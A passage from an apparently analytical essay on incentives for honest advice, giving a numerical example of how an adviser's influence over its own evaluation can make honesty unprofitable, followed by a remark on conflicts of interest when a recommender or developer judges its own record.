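where γ is how much honesty pays when the evaluation is independent, D is the adviser's own stake in the decision, L is how strongly the reward depends on the evaluation, and ε is how far the adviser can sway that evaluation. Suppose γ is 10, D is 4 and L is 20. If ε is 0.1, the right-hand side is 8 and honesty pays. If ε is 0.3, it is 16, and the condition fails. Larger rewards can't rescue it, because they raise γ and L together. They can outweigh an adviser's interest in the decision, but not an adviser's influence over the judge.

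A recommender has a conflict of interest if it decides, after a failure, whether adopters did enough for its advice to count as tested. A developer has the same conflict when it decides whether it has kept its own promise.
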